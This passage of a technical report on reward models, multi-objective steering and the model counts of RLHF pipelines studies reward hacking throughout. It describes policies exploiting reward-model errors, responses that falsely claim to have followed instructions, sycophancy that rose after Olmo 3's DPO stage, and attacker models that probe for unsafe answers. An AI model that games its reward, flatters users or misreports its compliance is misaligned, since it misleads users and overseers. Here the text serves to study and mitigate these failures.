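Ramé and colleagues explain why averaging the weights of reward models can work better than averaging their scores. In a simplified model with two layers, suppose each fine-tuning run learns a certain feature with probability $p$. The feature's contribution is proportional to $p$ when the scores are averaged, but to $p^2$ when the weights are averaged, because the feature has to survive in both layers. If 90% of runs learn to recognize a faithful summary and 20% memorize some mislabeled examples, the first feature contributes 4.5 times as much as the second with averaged scores and about 20 times as much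 with averaged weights. In an experiment with 25% of the labels flipped, WARM did memorize fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

A policy trained against a WARM model built from six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single reward model. The large PaLM model that judged the comparisons had also labeled the preference data, so the result shows how well WARM recovered that model's preferences and is weaker evidence about people's. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking further but didn't improve the best result. WARM also did better than an ordinary ensemble, but Ramé and colleagues made that comparison only with two reward models.

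WARM produces a single score, so it gives up the protection of taking the minimum of several scores or penalizing disagreement among them. It also requires shared pretraining, which rules out the pretraining differences that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. If every run rewards length, $p$ is 1 and the averaged model will reward length too, as Ramé and colleagues acknowledge.

### Several heads or adapters on one base

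A reward model can have several output heads that all predict the same overall preference. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear heads on a 1.3-billion-parameter network and used the lowest of their scores. During PPO, this reached about the same true quality as three separate reward models, and both did better than a single reward model. A larger reward model again replaced people as the measure of true quality.

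Like ArmoRM's outputs, the extra heads add almost no memory and need no extra passes over a response. The model with three heads also needed only one pass through the data in training, while the three separate models needed three each, nine in total.

But the heads can differ only in how they weigh the same features, so none of them can detect a distinction that those features don't capture. The heads may have closely matched a full ensemble partly because the ensemble's members came from the same pretrained model and so differed little from one another.

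LoRA adapters allow more variation because each one changes the features inside the network. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on another reward model design, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than linear heads. The table compares the options for a five-member ensemble at 7 billion parameters, with rank-128 adapters.

| Design | Memory for weights | Passes per response | Reward model training | Shows disagreement |
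|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate models | 70 GB | 5 | Five full runs | Yes |
| Five LoRA adapters | About 18 GB | 5 | Five adapter runs | Yes |
| Five heads | 14 GB | 1 | One full run | Yes, but only between heads |
| WARM | 14 GB | 1 | Five full runs | No |

All three smaller designs depend on a single pretrained model. A team could vary the pretraining without doing any itself by building an ensemble of reward models from different public language models, but that ensemble would need the full 70 GB.

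### Uncertainty from a single network

Newer work tries to flag likely errors without an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists several approaches, including reward models that predict both a score and its variance. This variance mainly reflects how noisy the labels are for a given kind of response, not whether the response is unlike the training data.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates a single reward model's uncertainty and uses it to compute GRPO's advantages. The uncertainty estimates have a statistical guarantee, but such guarantees usually assume that new responses resemble the calibration data, which becomes less true as the policy trains. The paper calls the computational overhead of ensembles prohibitive. That seems too strong for frozen reward models of 7 billion parameters, where adding four more raises GRPO's memory from 154 GB to 210 GB, though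 it is fair for much larger ones.

Another option is for a generative judge to write several verdicts on the same response. Yuan and colleagues averaged three scores per response in their self-rewarding experiments, and *Soft-SVeRL* used eight judgements per item. Repeated judging needs no extra weights, but each verdict requires more generation.

Repeated sampling averages out the randomness in a judge's verdicts but leaves its consistent errors. If a judge gives a padded answer 7, 8 and 9 when it deserves a 5, the average of more samples will stay near 8. Changing the prompt can cancel an error that the team already knows about. For example, judges can favor a response for its position, and repeating the comparison in the same order would keep that bias. So when Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2 to compare responses, they took the majority of sixteen verdicts, eight with the responses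 in each order.

Using different judges doesn't help if they all follow the same faulty instructions, as Mahmoud and colleagues' three strong judges did with the medical rubric.

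## Can one policy serve different weightings of values after training?

However many reward models score its responses, a policy usually trains for a single weighting of the values they measure. Users and institutions may want different weightings. A homework service for children might put most of the weight on harmlessness, while a toxicology lab might put it on helpfulness. The direct solution is to train one policy for each weighting, using the weighted sum of the scores as its reward:

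$$r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\, r_j(x,y)$$

The weights add up to 1, so in steps of 0.1 there are 11 possible weightings of two values, 66 of three and 1,001 of five. Training a separate policy for each weighting of three values produces 66 policies, which take 924 GB to store at 7 billion parameters each. The table compares this approach with the alternatives for three values, assuming each value has its own scorer.

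| Approach | Policies trained | Networks stored for serving | Networks run per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per weighting | 66 | 66 | 1 |
| Rewarded soups | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Conditional policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guided generation, token by token | 0 | 4 | 4 at every token |
| Best-of-16 | 0 | 4 | 4, on 16 responses |
| Prompting | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first three approaches need reward models only during training. Guided generation and best-of-16 need them for every answer. Best-of-16 uses four networks, but a single reward model with one output per value would reduce that to two.

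### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one policy for each value from the same starting model, then average the policies' parameters $\theta_j$ using the user's weights:

$$\theta(w) = \sum_j w_j\, \theta_j$$

If a parameter is 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9 in the three policies, averaging them with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 1.04. As with WARM's reward models, the averaging depends on the policies sharing the same pretraining.

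The method works if the mixture scores at least as well on each value as the weighted average of the separate policies' scores. Suppose one policy scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and another scores 0 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. An equal mixture should then score at least 1 on both.

Rame and colleagues tested this on summarization with LLaMA 7B and two reward models. Rewarded soups, which took two training runs, nearly matched a series of policies trained separately for each weighting. They measured the area between each method's results and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for rewarded soups and 0.340 for the separately trained policies. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for rewarded soups and 1.186 for the separately trained policies.

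On chat, however, *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that separately trained policies consistently did better than rewarded soups, so averaging model weights can lose some quality.

A merged policy takes no more computing resources to run than an ordinary one. But if users with different weightings send requests at the same time, each weighting needs its own merged copy. LoRA adapters, which Rame and colleagues used in their language experiments, avoid this because a server can keep one base model and mix the adapters as needed.

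### Putting the desired scores in the prompt

A conditional policy receives the user's priorities as part of its input. In Rewards-in-Context (RiC), the reward models first score every response in a dataset. Training then adds those scores to the prompt and teaches the policy to reproduce the response:

$$L = -\log \pi(y \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_N)$$

Bad responses are useful here too, because the policy trains on them paired with low scores. After training, a prompt that asks for high scores should produce a good response. SteerLM, a 2023 method, had already trained on ratings of several attributes in this way. Yang and colleagues point out that it used a few fixed levels, such as 0 to 10, and didn't try to find the best trade-offs between attributes.

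The RiC policy takes target scores as input, so a user's weights must first be converted into scores. Yang and colleagues set the target to the highest score for any value whose weight is at least $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of values, and to lower scores for the rest. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and scores from −3 to 3, the targets are 3 for the first value and −0.6 for the second. Targets proportional to the weights work poorly, because two equally weighted values would each get a middling target.

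Few responses in the original dataset score near the best available trade-offs, so RiC adds rounds in which the policy writes new responses to prompts requesting such scores. RiC discards the responses that fall below a threshold on every value and trains the policy on the rest.

Yang and colleagues report 54.0 GPU-hours for RiC without the extra rounds and 153.2 with two of them. Rewarded soups took 622.7 GPU-hours for two values, and training a separate policy for each of five weightings took 1,477.1. RiC also achieved better trade-offs in their tests.

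### Choosing which weightings to train on

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) puts the weights in the prompt, with wording such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Its method, MAESTRO, trains the policy with PPO and uses the same weights to compute the reward. Each value has a small critic head on the policy's network, so the method needs no separate critics.

Training has to sample weightings from some distribution, and the best distribution depends on the values. Lee and colleagues found that concentrating on nearly equal weights was the best of three fixed choices for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humor and helpfulness. MAESTRO adjusts the distribution during training to favor the weightings on which the policy currently earns the least:

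$$\max_\theta \min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\left[\sum_j w_j\, r_j(x,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $p$ for the distribution of weightings. A reward can also be low because the value is hard to satisfy or because its reward model uses a lower scale. To reduce the effect of differing scales, MAESTRO compares each score with others in the same batch when it adjusts the distribution.

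The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. Hypervolume is the area of score combinations that a method's policies match or beat, so larger is better. The GPU-hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | GPU-hours | Hypervolume, harmless and helpful | Hypervolume, humorous and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for each of 11 weightings | 101.94 | – | – |
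| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 |
| RiC | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 |

Bone Soups also averages policies, but trains each one on a mixture of rewards rather than a single one. Panacea is a conditional method that puts the preference weights inside an adapter. In Lee and colleagues' plots, MAESTRO matches or beats the 11 separate policies, but Lee and colleagues don't give a hypervolume for those policies. On summarization, where the two reward models hardly conflicted, MAESTRO and Bone Soups scored about the same, at 1.48 and 1.47.

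MAESTRO takes few GPU-hours because it needs only one PPO run. The 11 separate runs took about 9.3 GPU-hours each, almost the same as MAESTRO's 8.95. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, where a PPO run took about 295 GPU-hours, RiC took half as long as one PPO run, but in the MAESTRO comparison it took more than twice as long. GPU-hours from the two studies can't be compared directly, and RiC's advantage over PPO depends heavily on how each is set up.

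Lee and colleagues also scored the finished responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while RiC's scores fell sharply, which suggests that RiC had learned the quirks of its original reward models. However, the main reward models were small and responses were limited to 128 tokens, so the result may not hold for longer answers.

### Training the adapters together

A conditional policy can also mix adapters instead of reading weights from the prompt. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, introduce LambdaMix, which has one adapter for each value:

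$$W(w) = W_0 + c \sum_j w_j\, B_j A_j$$

$W_0$ is the frozen base and $c$ is a fixed scale. Rewarded soups would train the adapters separately and mix them afterwards. LambdaMix trains them together with GRPO, and each update uses the same weights to mix the adapters and combine the rewards. The adapters therefore learn from responses they produced together.

With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, LambdaMix used one run and 32,000 responses. Merging two separately trained adapters took 64,000 responses, and training five policies for five fixed weightings took 160,000. On helpfulness and harmlessness, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.874. The best of the other methods, a policy that reads the weights from its prompt, had a hypervolume of 0.776. Changing the weights moved LambdaMix's average helpfulness score by 1.93 points and the prompted policy's by 0.30.

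The wide range clearly comes from varying the mixture and the reward together. When training varied only one of them, the helpfulness score moved by at most 0.14. The cause of the higher hypervolume is less certain. A control run with the same two adapters, trained only on equal weights, reached 0.820, which is nearly halfway from the prompted policy's hypervolume to LambdaMix's. Training on different weightings can't explain that part of LambdaMix's lead.

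The wording of the prompt may also explain part of the gap between LambdaMix and prompt conditioning. The prompt listed the weights beside short labels such as "pku_helpfulness", without explaining the labels. When Lee and colleagues removed the descriptions of the values from MAESTRO's prompt, the policy covered less of the range near the extremes. *One Model for All* (2026) describes another policy that is trained once and steered afterwards, a property it calls controllability, as opposed to alignment with one fixed set of preferences. In Karouzos and Aletras's tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, its method moved helpfulness by 0.58 points, and LambdaMix moved it by 0.79.

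LambdaMix also worked with rewards that a program can check. On math problems with formatting rules, increasing the weight on correctness raised a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 47.0% to 95.3%, while compliance with the rules fell from 97.8% to 74.5%. But with an Olmo 3 model, a method that trains separate adapters and a router to choose between them had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix on both tasks. Karouzos and Aletras tested only two values at a time, so it is still unclear how well joint training works with 10 or 19 values.

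### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling needs no policy training at all. The service returns whichever of the policy's $n$ responses has the highest weighted score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} \sum_j w_j\, r_j(x, y_i)$$

Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and response B scores 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, A wins by 0.78 to 0.64, but if the weights are reversed, B wins by 0.76 to 0.42. Changing the weights needs no training, and the service could reuse the scores it already has.

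Best-of-16 adds computation to every answer. With a single reward model the same size as the policy, generating 16 responses takes the equivalent of 16 forward passes, and scoring them takes 16 more. An ordinary answer takes one, so best-of-16 adds 31. A PPO run with InstructGPT's 256,000 responses takes about 2.56 million passes, by the earlier count of ten per response. Best-of-16 would add that much computation after about 83,000 answers, which a service answering a million questions a day would reach in about two hours.

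Training 66 separate policies would take as much computation as best-of-16 adds over 5.5 million answers. Best-of-16 therefore suits testing a weighting or serving a few requests best. GPUs can generate the 16 responses in parallel, so a user may not wait much longer, but the same GPUs can serve fewer people. With 300-token responses and a policy like Llama 2 7B, the 16 candidates also need about 2.5 GB of KV cache, compared with 0.16 GB for a single response.

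Best-of-n can only choose from what the policy writes. If one response in 100 has the right balance of values, a sample of 16 has a 15% chance of containing one. A larger sample improves the odds but also makes it more likely that the chosen response scores highly because of an error in the reward model, as Coste and colleagues found with noisy labels.

### Guiding each token

Guidance can start before the response is finished. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a setup in which each value has its own scorer for partial responses, and the user supplies the weights. A common way to combine them is

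$$\pi_w(t \mid s) \propto \pi(t \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j w_j\, q_j(s,t)\right)$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $t$ is a possible next token and $q_j$ is the score for value $j$. This has the same form as the best policy in the derivation of DPO, applied one token at a time.

For example, suppose the policy would begin with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time. The harmlessness scorer gives "Sure" a 0 and "Sorry" a 1, the helpfulness scorer gives both the same score, and β is 1. The probability of "Sorry" rises to 45% if harmlessness has a weight of 0.2, and to 60% if the weight is 0.8.

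An ordinary reward model suits this job poorly because it trains on finished responses and would need a separate pass for every possible next token. Controlled Decoding, an early method of this kind, trains a scorer to predict the final reward from a partial response, much as a critic does. GenARM's reward models score every possible next token in a single pass, as a language model does. According to Karouzos and Aletras, GenARM uses a separate reward model for each value, while its successor PARM uses one model that takes the weight of each value as input.

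With three values and networks of 7 billion parameters, using a separate scorer for each value raises the memory for parameters from 14 GB to 56 GB, and each token needs four passes instead of one. A single scorer that takes the weighting of values as input brings the totals to 28 GB and two passes. Both designs use less computation than best-of-16, but the scorers have to run before the policy can choose each token. Smaller scorers would need less memory and computation.

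Multi-objective decoding trains one policy per value and combines their next-token predictions. It trains as many policies as rewarded soups but, as Lee and colleagues note, has to run all of them at every token.

### Training nothing

A prompt can directly ask a model to respond in line with a particular value. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) tested this on 1,000 dialogues, using a 13-billion-parameter model from which other developers had removed the usual moral guardrails. One prompt asked only for a short response, and the other also asked that the response align with a named value. A classifier was then used to detect that value in the response and the turn before it.

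On average across Schwartz's ten basic values, the classifier found the requested value in 55% of cases with the plain prompt and 82% with the value prompt. Abbo and Belpaeme's score, which also penalizes responses that lose a value, rose from 0.57 to 0.83. It rose most for self-direction, from 0.39 to 0.85, and least for conformity, from 0.44 to 0.54.

These figures show that a prompt can have a large effect, but the classifier had an F1 of only 0.66, and a response can mention a value without upholding it. The model was also asked for only one value at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can follow a 70/30 weighting of two values.

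Following exact weights seems to be harder. *MATO* (2026) reports that prompting aligned responses well overall, but changing the weights in the prompt didn't produce an even range of trade-offs. Trained methods, including RiC and separate policies, responded more smoothly to the weights but generally scored lower. Lee and colleagues gave the same weighted prompts to MAESTRO's policy and to the untrained base model, for two values the policy hadn't trained on. The policy's scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the base model's. Llama 2 7B is an old model, so newer ones may follow such prompts better.

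Choosing which values to mention may matter more than stating every weight. Poole and Jahanbakhsh saw the same pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as with Llama. The correlation with a person's priorities was 0.064 without personalization, 0.214 with all 19 priorities in the prompt, and 0.354 with only the selected ones.

They also tested activation steering, which adds a stored vector for each selected value to the model's hidden states. The vectors come from differences between the hidden states on contrasting responses, so the policy needs no further training. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, steering alone gave a correlation of 0.336, slightly below the 0.372 from prompting. Combining steering with prompting gave 0.478, close to the 0.522 from prompts and trained adapters. However, the combination lowered the AI judge's score for logical quality to 3.16 out of 5, the lowest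 of any method.

### Safety checks that reuse the policy's hidden states

A policy with adjustable weights can become less safe when a user lowers the weight on harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs and restricting those settings where necessary. A service can also check each response with a safety classifier that doesn't depend on the user's weights.

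A separate classifier of 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB and an extra pass over every response. A linear probe on the policy's hidden states takes about 8 KB, the same as a linear critic head, and uses numbers the policy has already computed. The probe's accuracy depends on whether those states separate harmful text from harmless text. POISE's probe predicted success on math problems well, but that doesn't show how accurately a probe would detect harm. Mixing adapters or adding steering vectors also changes the hidden states, so a probe that is accurate at one weighting may miss harmful responses at another.

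## How many models do published pipelines use?

The InstructGPT pipeline trained four models and used four networks during PPO. People did most of the other work, such as writing demonstrations and ranking responses. Many developers have since dropped the critic and the conventional reward model, but they have also given other models much of the work that people did.

Four technical reports give enough detail for a rough count. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describe models from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and a smaller version. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the table, a network counts as another model after each stage of training, as it did in the earlier count for InstructGPT.

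| Recipe | Models trained | Networks in use while the policy trains | Models that prepare data or training targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 4 | 4 | The team's own models, whose responses people ranked |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | At least 4 | The policy and several judges, some of which may share its weights | An instruction writer, simulators, an attacker and judges |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | 3 | 2 during DPO | At least 3, all from other developers |
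| Kimi K2.5, 2026 | At least 2, plus in-house specialists | The policy, judges and frozen helper agents | K2, K2 Thinking and the specialists |
| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | At least 23 | For each specialist, a policy that is also the judge, and probably a reference model | More than ten specialists |

DeepSeek's total of 23 models is based on assuming 11 specialists, the fewest that "more than ten" allows. Each specialist counts as two models, one after supervised fine-tuning and another after the reinforcement learning that follows, so the total is 22 specialist models plus the final model.

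Pipelines clearly use more models outside the training loop than they used to, but it is less clear that they use fewer inside it. DeepSeek's loop now has fewer models, but Moonshot AI replaced the critic and the reward model with several judges, and K2.5 added helper agents.

### What supplies the reward

None of the three newer reinforcement learning recipes in the next table uses a critic. The Kimi models use the average reward of several responses as the baseline, and DeepSeek-V4 uses GRPO, which does the same. Li and colleagues also list Qwen3 and MiniMax models among recent systems trained without a critic, although VAPO and a few other methods have reintroduced the critic.

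The size of these models is a strong reason to avoid a critic. By the earlier byte count, a critic as large as the bigger DeepSeek-V4 model would need about 29 TB of memory, which would fill 360 GPUs with 80 GB each.

| Recipe | Reward for checkable tasks | Training signal for open-ended tasks | Critic | Limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Reward model | Reward model | Yes | KL penalty against a frozen reference |
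| Kimi K2 | Programs and tests, with some model judges | The model ranks its own responses using rubrics | No | Penalty against the previous policy |
| Olmo 3 | Verifiable rewards, after DPO | Preference pairs | None in DPO | Frozen reference in the DPO loss |
| Kimi K2.5 | Rules | Generative reward models with several rubrics | No | Penalty against the previous policy |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and tests | The policy judges responses using rubrics | No | GRPO settings close to DeepSeek's earlier ones |

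*DeepSeek-V4* describes GRPO without giving a KL coefficient. But it mentions reference models when explaining how the system stores weights at low precision, so DeepSeek probably still uses a KL penalty somewhere in training.

The Kimi models have a penalty but don't need a frozen reference copy. For each response, K2's loss is

$$\left(r - \bar r - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

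where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the response. Suppose a response scores 0.3 above average and $\tau$ is 1. The loss is zero when the response is 35% more probable than before ($e^{0.3} = 1.35$), so the update has no reason to go further.

As in PPO, saved log-probabilities can replace the old policy. The penalty limits each update but not the total drift over a run. To prevent forgetting, K2 also trains on selected high-quality examples during reinforcement learning, much as InstructGPT did with ordinary text.

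### Developers' accounts of self-judging

DeepSeek used a much simpler reward for R1-Zero, an early version of its January 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, reports that R1-Zero was trained with GRPO, using only rules that checked the accuracy and format of its answers. DeepSeek left out neural reward models because of the risk of reward hacking. It also tried and abandoned models that score each reasoning step, partly because it is hard to define a step or tell whether an intermediate one is correct.

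For open-ended tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the usual reward model with a generative reward model (GRM), a judge that reads a rubric and writes an evaluation. The paper states that "the actor network natively functions as the GRM", so the policy and the judge are the same model. Reinforcement learning trains it in both roles, as in URPO.

According to DeepSeek, self-judging gives highly robust scores and needs only a small set of varied human annotations. But the description includes no comparison with a frozen or separate judge. DeepSeek-V4 shows that self-judging can be part of a successful large-scale recipe, but not how much it contributed or whether another judge would have done better.

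The evidence on Kimi K2 is less explicit. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, the company's announcement, says that the model "acts as its own critic" on tasks without checkable answers. The technical report says that the model judges its own outputs, but also refers to a "K2 actor" that writes responses and a "K2 critic" that ranks them. These could be one network in two roles or two networks that started as copies. ("Critic" here means a judge, not a network that predicts expected reward.)

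The K2 critic compares responses in pairs, using three kinds of rubric. Core rubrics describe the values Moonshot AI wants in an assistant, a second set targets reward hacking, and human annotators write others for particular kinds of instruction. Some criteria can be mandatory, but the critic can weigh the rest against its own priorities, so reading the rubrics isn't enough to predict the reward. If it compares every pair, eight responses need 28 comparisons. Sharing the policy's weights would save memory but wouldn't reduce the computation these comparisons need.

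K2's critic first learns to judge responses from preference data during supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, it keeps training on responses that a program can check. For instance, if the program marks one of two solutions as correct, the critic can learn to rank that one higher. Moonshot AI expects this to improve the critic's judgements of open-ended responses too. This is a plausible way to keep those judgements tied to an external check, but detecting manipulative answers is a different task from detecting wrong calculations.

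*Kimi K2.5* describes its generative reward models as an extension of this approach, but does not say that they are the policy itself. They judge qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, level of detail and visual appeal. Moonshot AI uses different rubrics for different tasks to reduce reward hacking, but if the same underlying judge applies them all, the scores can still share its mistakes.

*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes a reward for open-ended tasks based on comparisons within a group of responses, rather than on a judge scoring one response at a time. It claims 2% to 10% higher consistency in open-ended evaluations.

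### Judges and helpers in the Kimi pipelines

Kimi K2's pipeline uses models for many narrower jobs. Moonshot AI trained a judge to find sentences that make factual claims the supplied text doesn't support, and uses it as a reward model. Another fine-tuned model writes instructions that test particular weaknesses. When a program can't check whether the policy followed an instruction, a language model does, and there is an extra check for responses that falsely claim to have complied.

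Some safety data comes from three models working together. An attack model writes a prompt meant to produce an unsafe answer, a target model responds, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. For tool-use training, simulated users and tools produce whole conversations, and another judge removes the failed ones. The supervised policy also acts as a filter, since its success rate on each problem shows whether the problem is too easy or too hard for reinforcement learning.

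These roles may not all be separate networks, since one general model with different prompts could play the attacker, the user and the judge. The count of at least four trained models therefore includes only the supervised model, the policy, the judge of factual support and the instruction writer.

K2.5 brings more networks back into training. In one form of training, the policy learns to divide a task among helper agents that work in parallel, which are frozen copies of the policy from earlier in its training. Moonshot AI doesn't train the helpers alongside the policy because a wrong final answer doesn't show which of them made the mistake. Training starts with small helpers and later switches to larger ones. The older K2 model also checks answers to some visual puzzles.

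### Distilling specialists into one model

DeepSeek first trains specialists in areas such as math and coding, including separate ones for different amounts of reasoning. It then uses on-policy distillation to combine them. The final model, called the student, writes a response, and a specialist computes how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards those of its teachers:

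$$L = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

Here $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_i$ is teacher $i$ and $w_i$ is that teacher's weight. The KL penalty uses the same kind of divergence, but here it pulls the policy towards new behaviour. The student needs no reward model or critic at this stage.

Suppose the student gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.22. Many earlier systems estimate it from the sampled token alone, which gives an advantage of +0.47 for the first token or −0.92 for the second. These estimates are correct on average but noisy. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, which it says makes training more stable.

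The teacher's output is hard to store because it takes 200 KB per position with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2 bytes per number. DeepSeek instead saves the teacher's last hidden state, which would take 8 KB per position at a width of 4,096, and recomputes the output when it is needed to train the student.

The teachers don't all have to be in GPU memory at once. Ten teachers with 1.6 trillion parameters each would take 8 TB even at half a byte per parameter. DeepSeek keeps their weights in central storage and loads them as needed. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so that no more than one teacher's output layer is on a GPU at a time. Using more teachers therefore adds training runs and storage but little peak GPU memory.

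DeepSeek previously used reinforcement learning to train one model on a mixture of tasks, but replaced this stage with distillation. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, distillation largely avoids the performance loss that often comes from mixed training or from averaging the specialists' weights.

Moonshot AI seems to have made a similar choice for its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, *Kimi K3* (2026). Third-party research notes, also titled *Kimi K3*, describe one supervised model, nine specialists for different combinations of subject and reasoning effort, and a final model produced by distillation. By this report's count, that is 11 trained models.

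DeepSeek also removed a small model from the finished service. Chat services often use one to decide whether a question needs a web search or to write a title for the conversation. DeepSeek-V4 does these jobs itself when the system adds a special token to the input. It can reuse the KV cache it has already built, so it doesn't have to process the conversation again as a separate model would.

### Who wrote Olmo 3's preference pairs?

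Olmo 3's DPO stage uses only a policy and a reference model, but several other models helped make its data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the 260,000 preference pairs into three groups.

The first 125,000 pairs need no judge. For each prompt, Qwen3-32B writes the preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B writes the rejected one. The larger model has about 53 times as many parameters, so the pipeline assumes that its response is better. The assumption will sometimes be wrong, but labelling this way takes very little compute.

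A GPT model judged the responses in another 125,000 pairs. The Olmo team first tried to improve its older data by using better models to write the responses, but this brought no gain. If both responses are good, the difference between them may be small or arbitrary. The team therefore made the rejected responses worse, and the new pairs worked significantly better than the old ones. Combining both groups of pairs worked better overall than using either alone.

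The last 10,000 pairs contain conversations of several turns. Half use synthetic context and half come from what the developers call self-talk.

The models that prepare the data can use a lot of computation. By the earlier count, one DPO update on a pair takes the equivalent of eight forward passes. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, writing a pair with the two Qwen models takes about 58% as much arithmetic as that update, if all responses have the same length. Writing the pairs could take a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic, but the developers can reuse them in later runs.

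These models can also affect the policy's behaviour. In the same study, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model showed sycophantic agreement (going along with what a user says to please them) more than twice as often after DPO, and the later reinforcement learning stage didn't reverse the increase. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophantic agreement than training on only the Qwen pairs. Checking only the two networks used in DPO would miss this influence.

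### What the reports leave out

*DeepSeek-V4* doesn't give the exact number of teachers or the size of its "minimal" set of human annotations. *Kimi K2.5* mentions "a suite of proprietary in-house expert models" as a source of fine-tuning data, but not how many there were. It is unclear whether K2's actor and critic share weights, and sharing them could reduce the memory requirement by terabytes.

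The totals also depend on whether they include models from earlier pipelines. K2 helped write K2.5's fine-tuning data, and K2 had its own judges and simulators. Olmo 3's data came partly from Qwen models that another company had already put through its own pipeline. Counting every earlier model would make the totals much larger and often impossible to work out.

A pipeline can use more models without using more computation. Training eleven specialist models briefly, each on one subject, could take less computation than training a single model on everything for a long time.

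OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release full training recipes for their leading models, so outsiders can't count the models in their pipelines or tell whether these developers use critics, separate reward models or dozens of specialists. The newer recipes here come from only three developers, all of which release their models' weights, so they are weak evidence about the whole industry.
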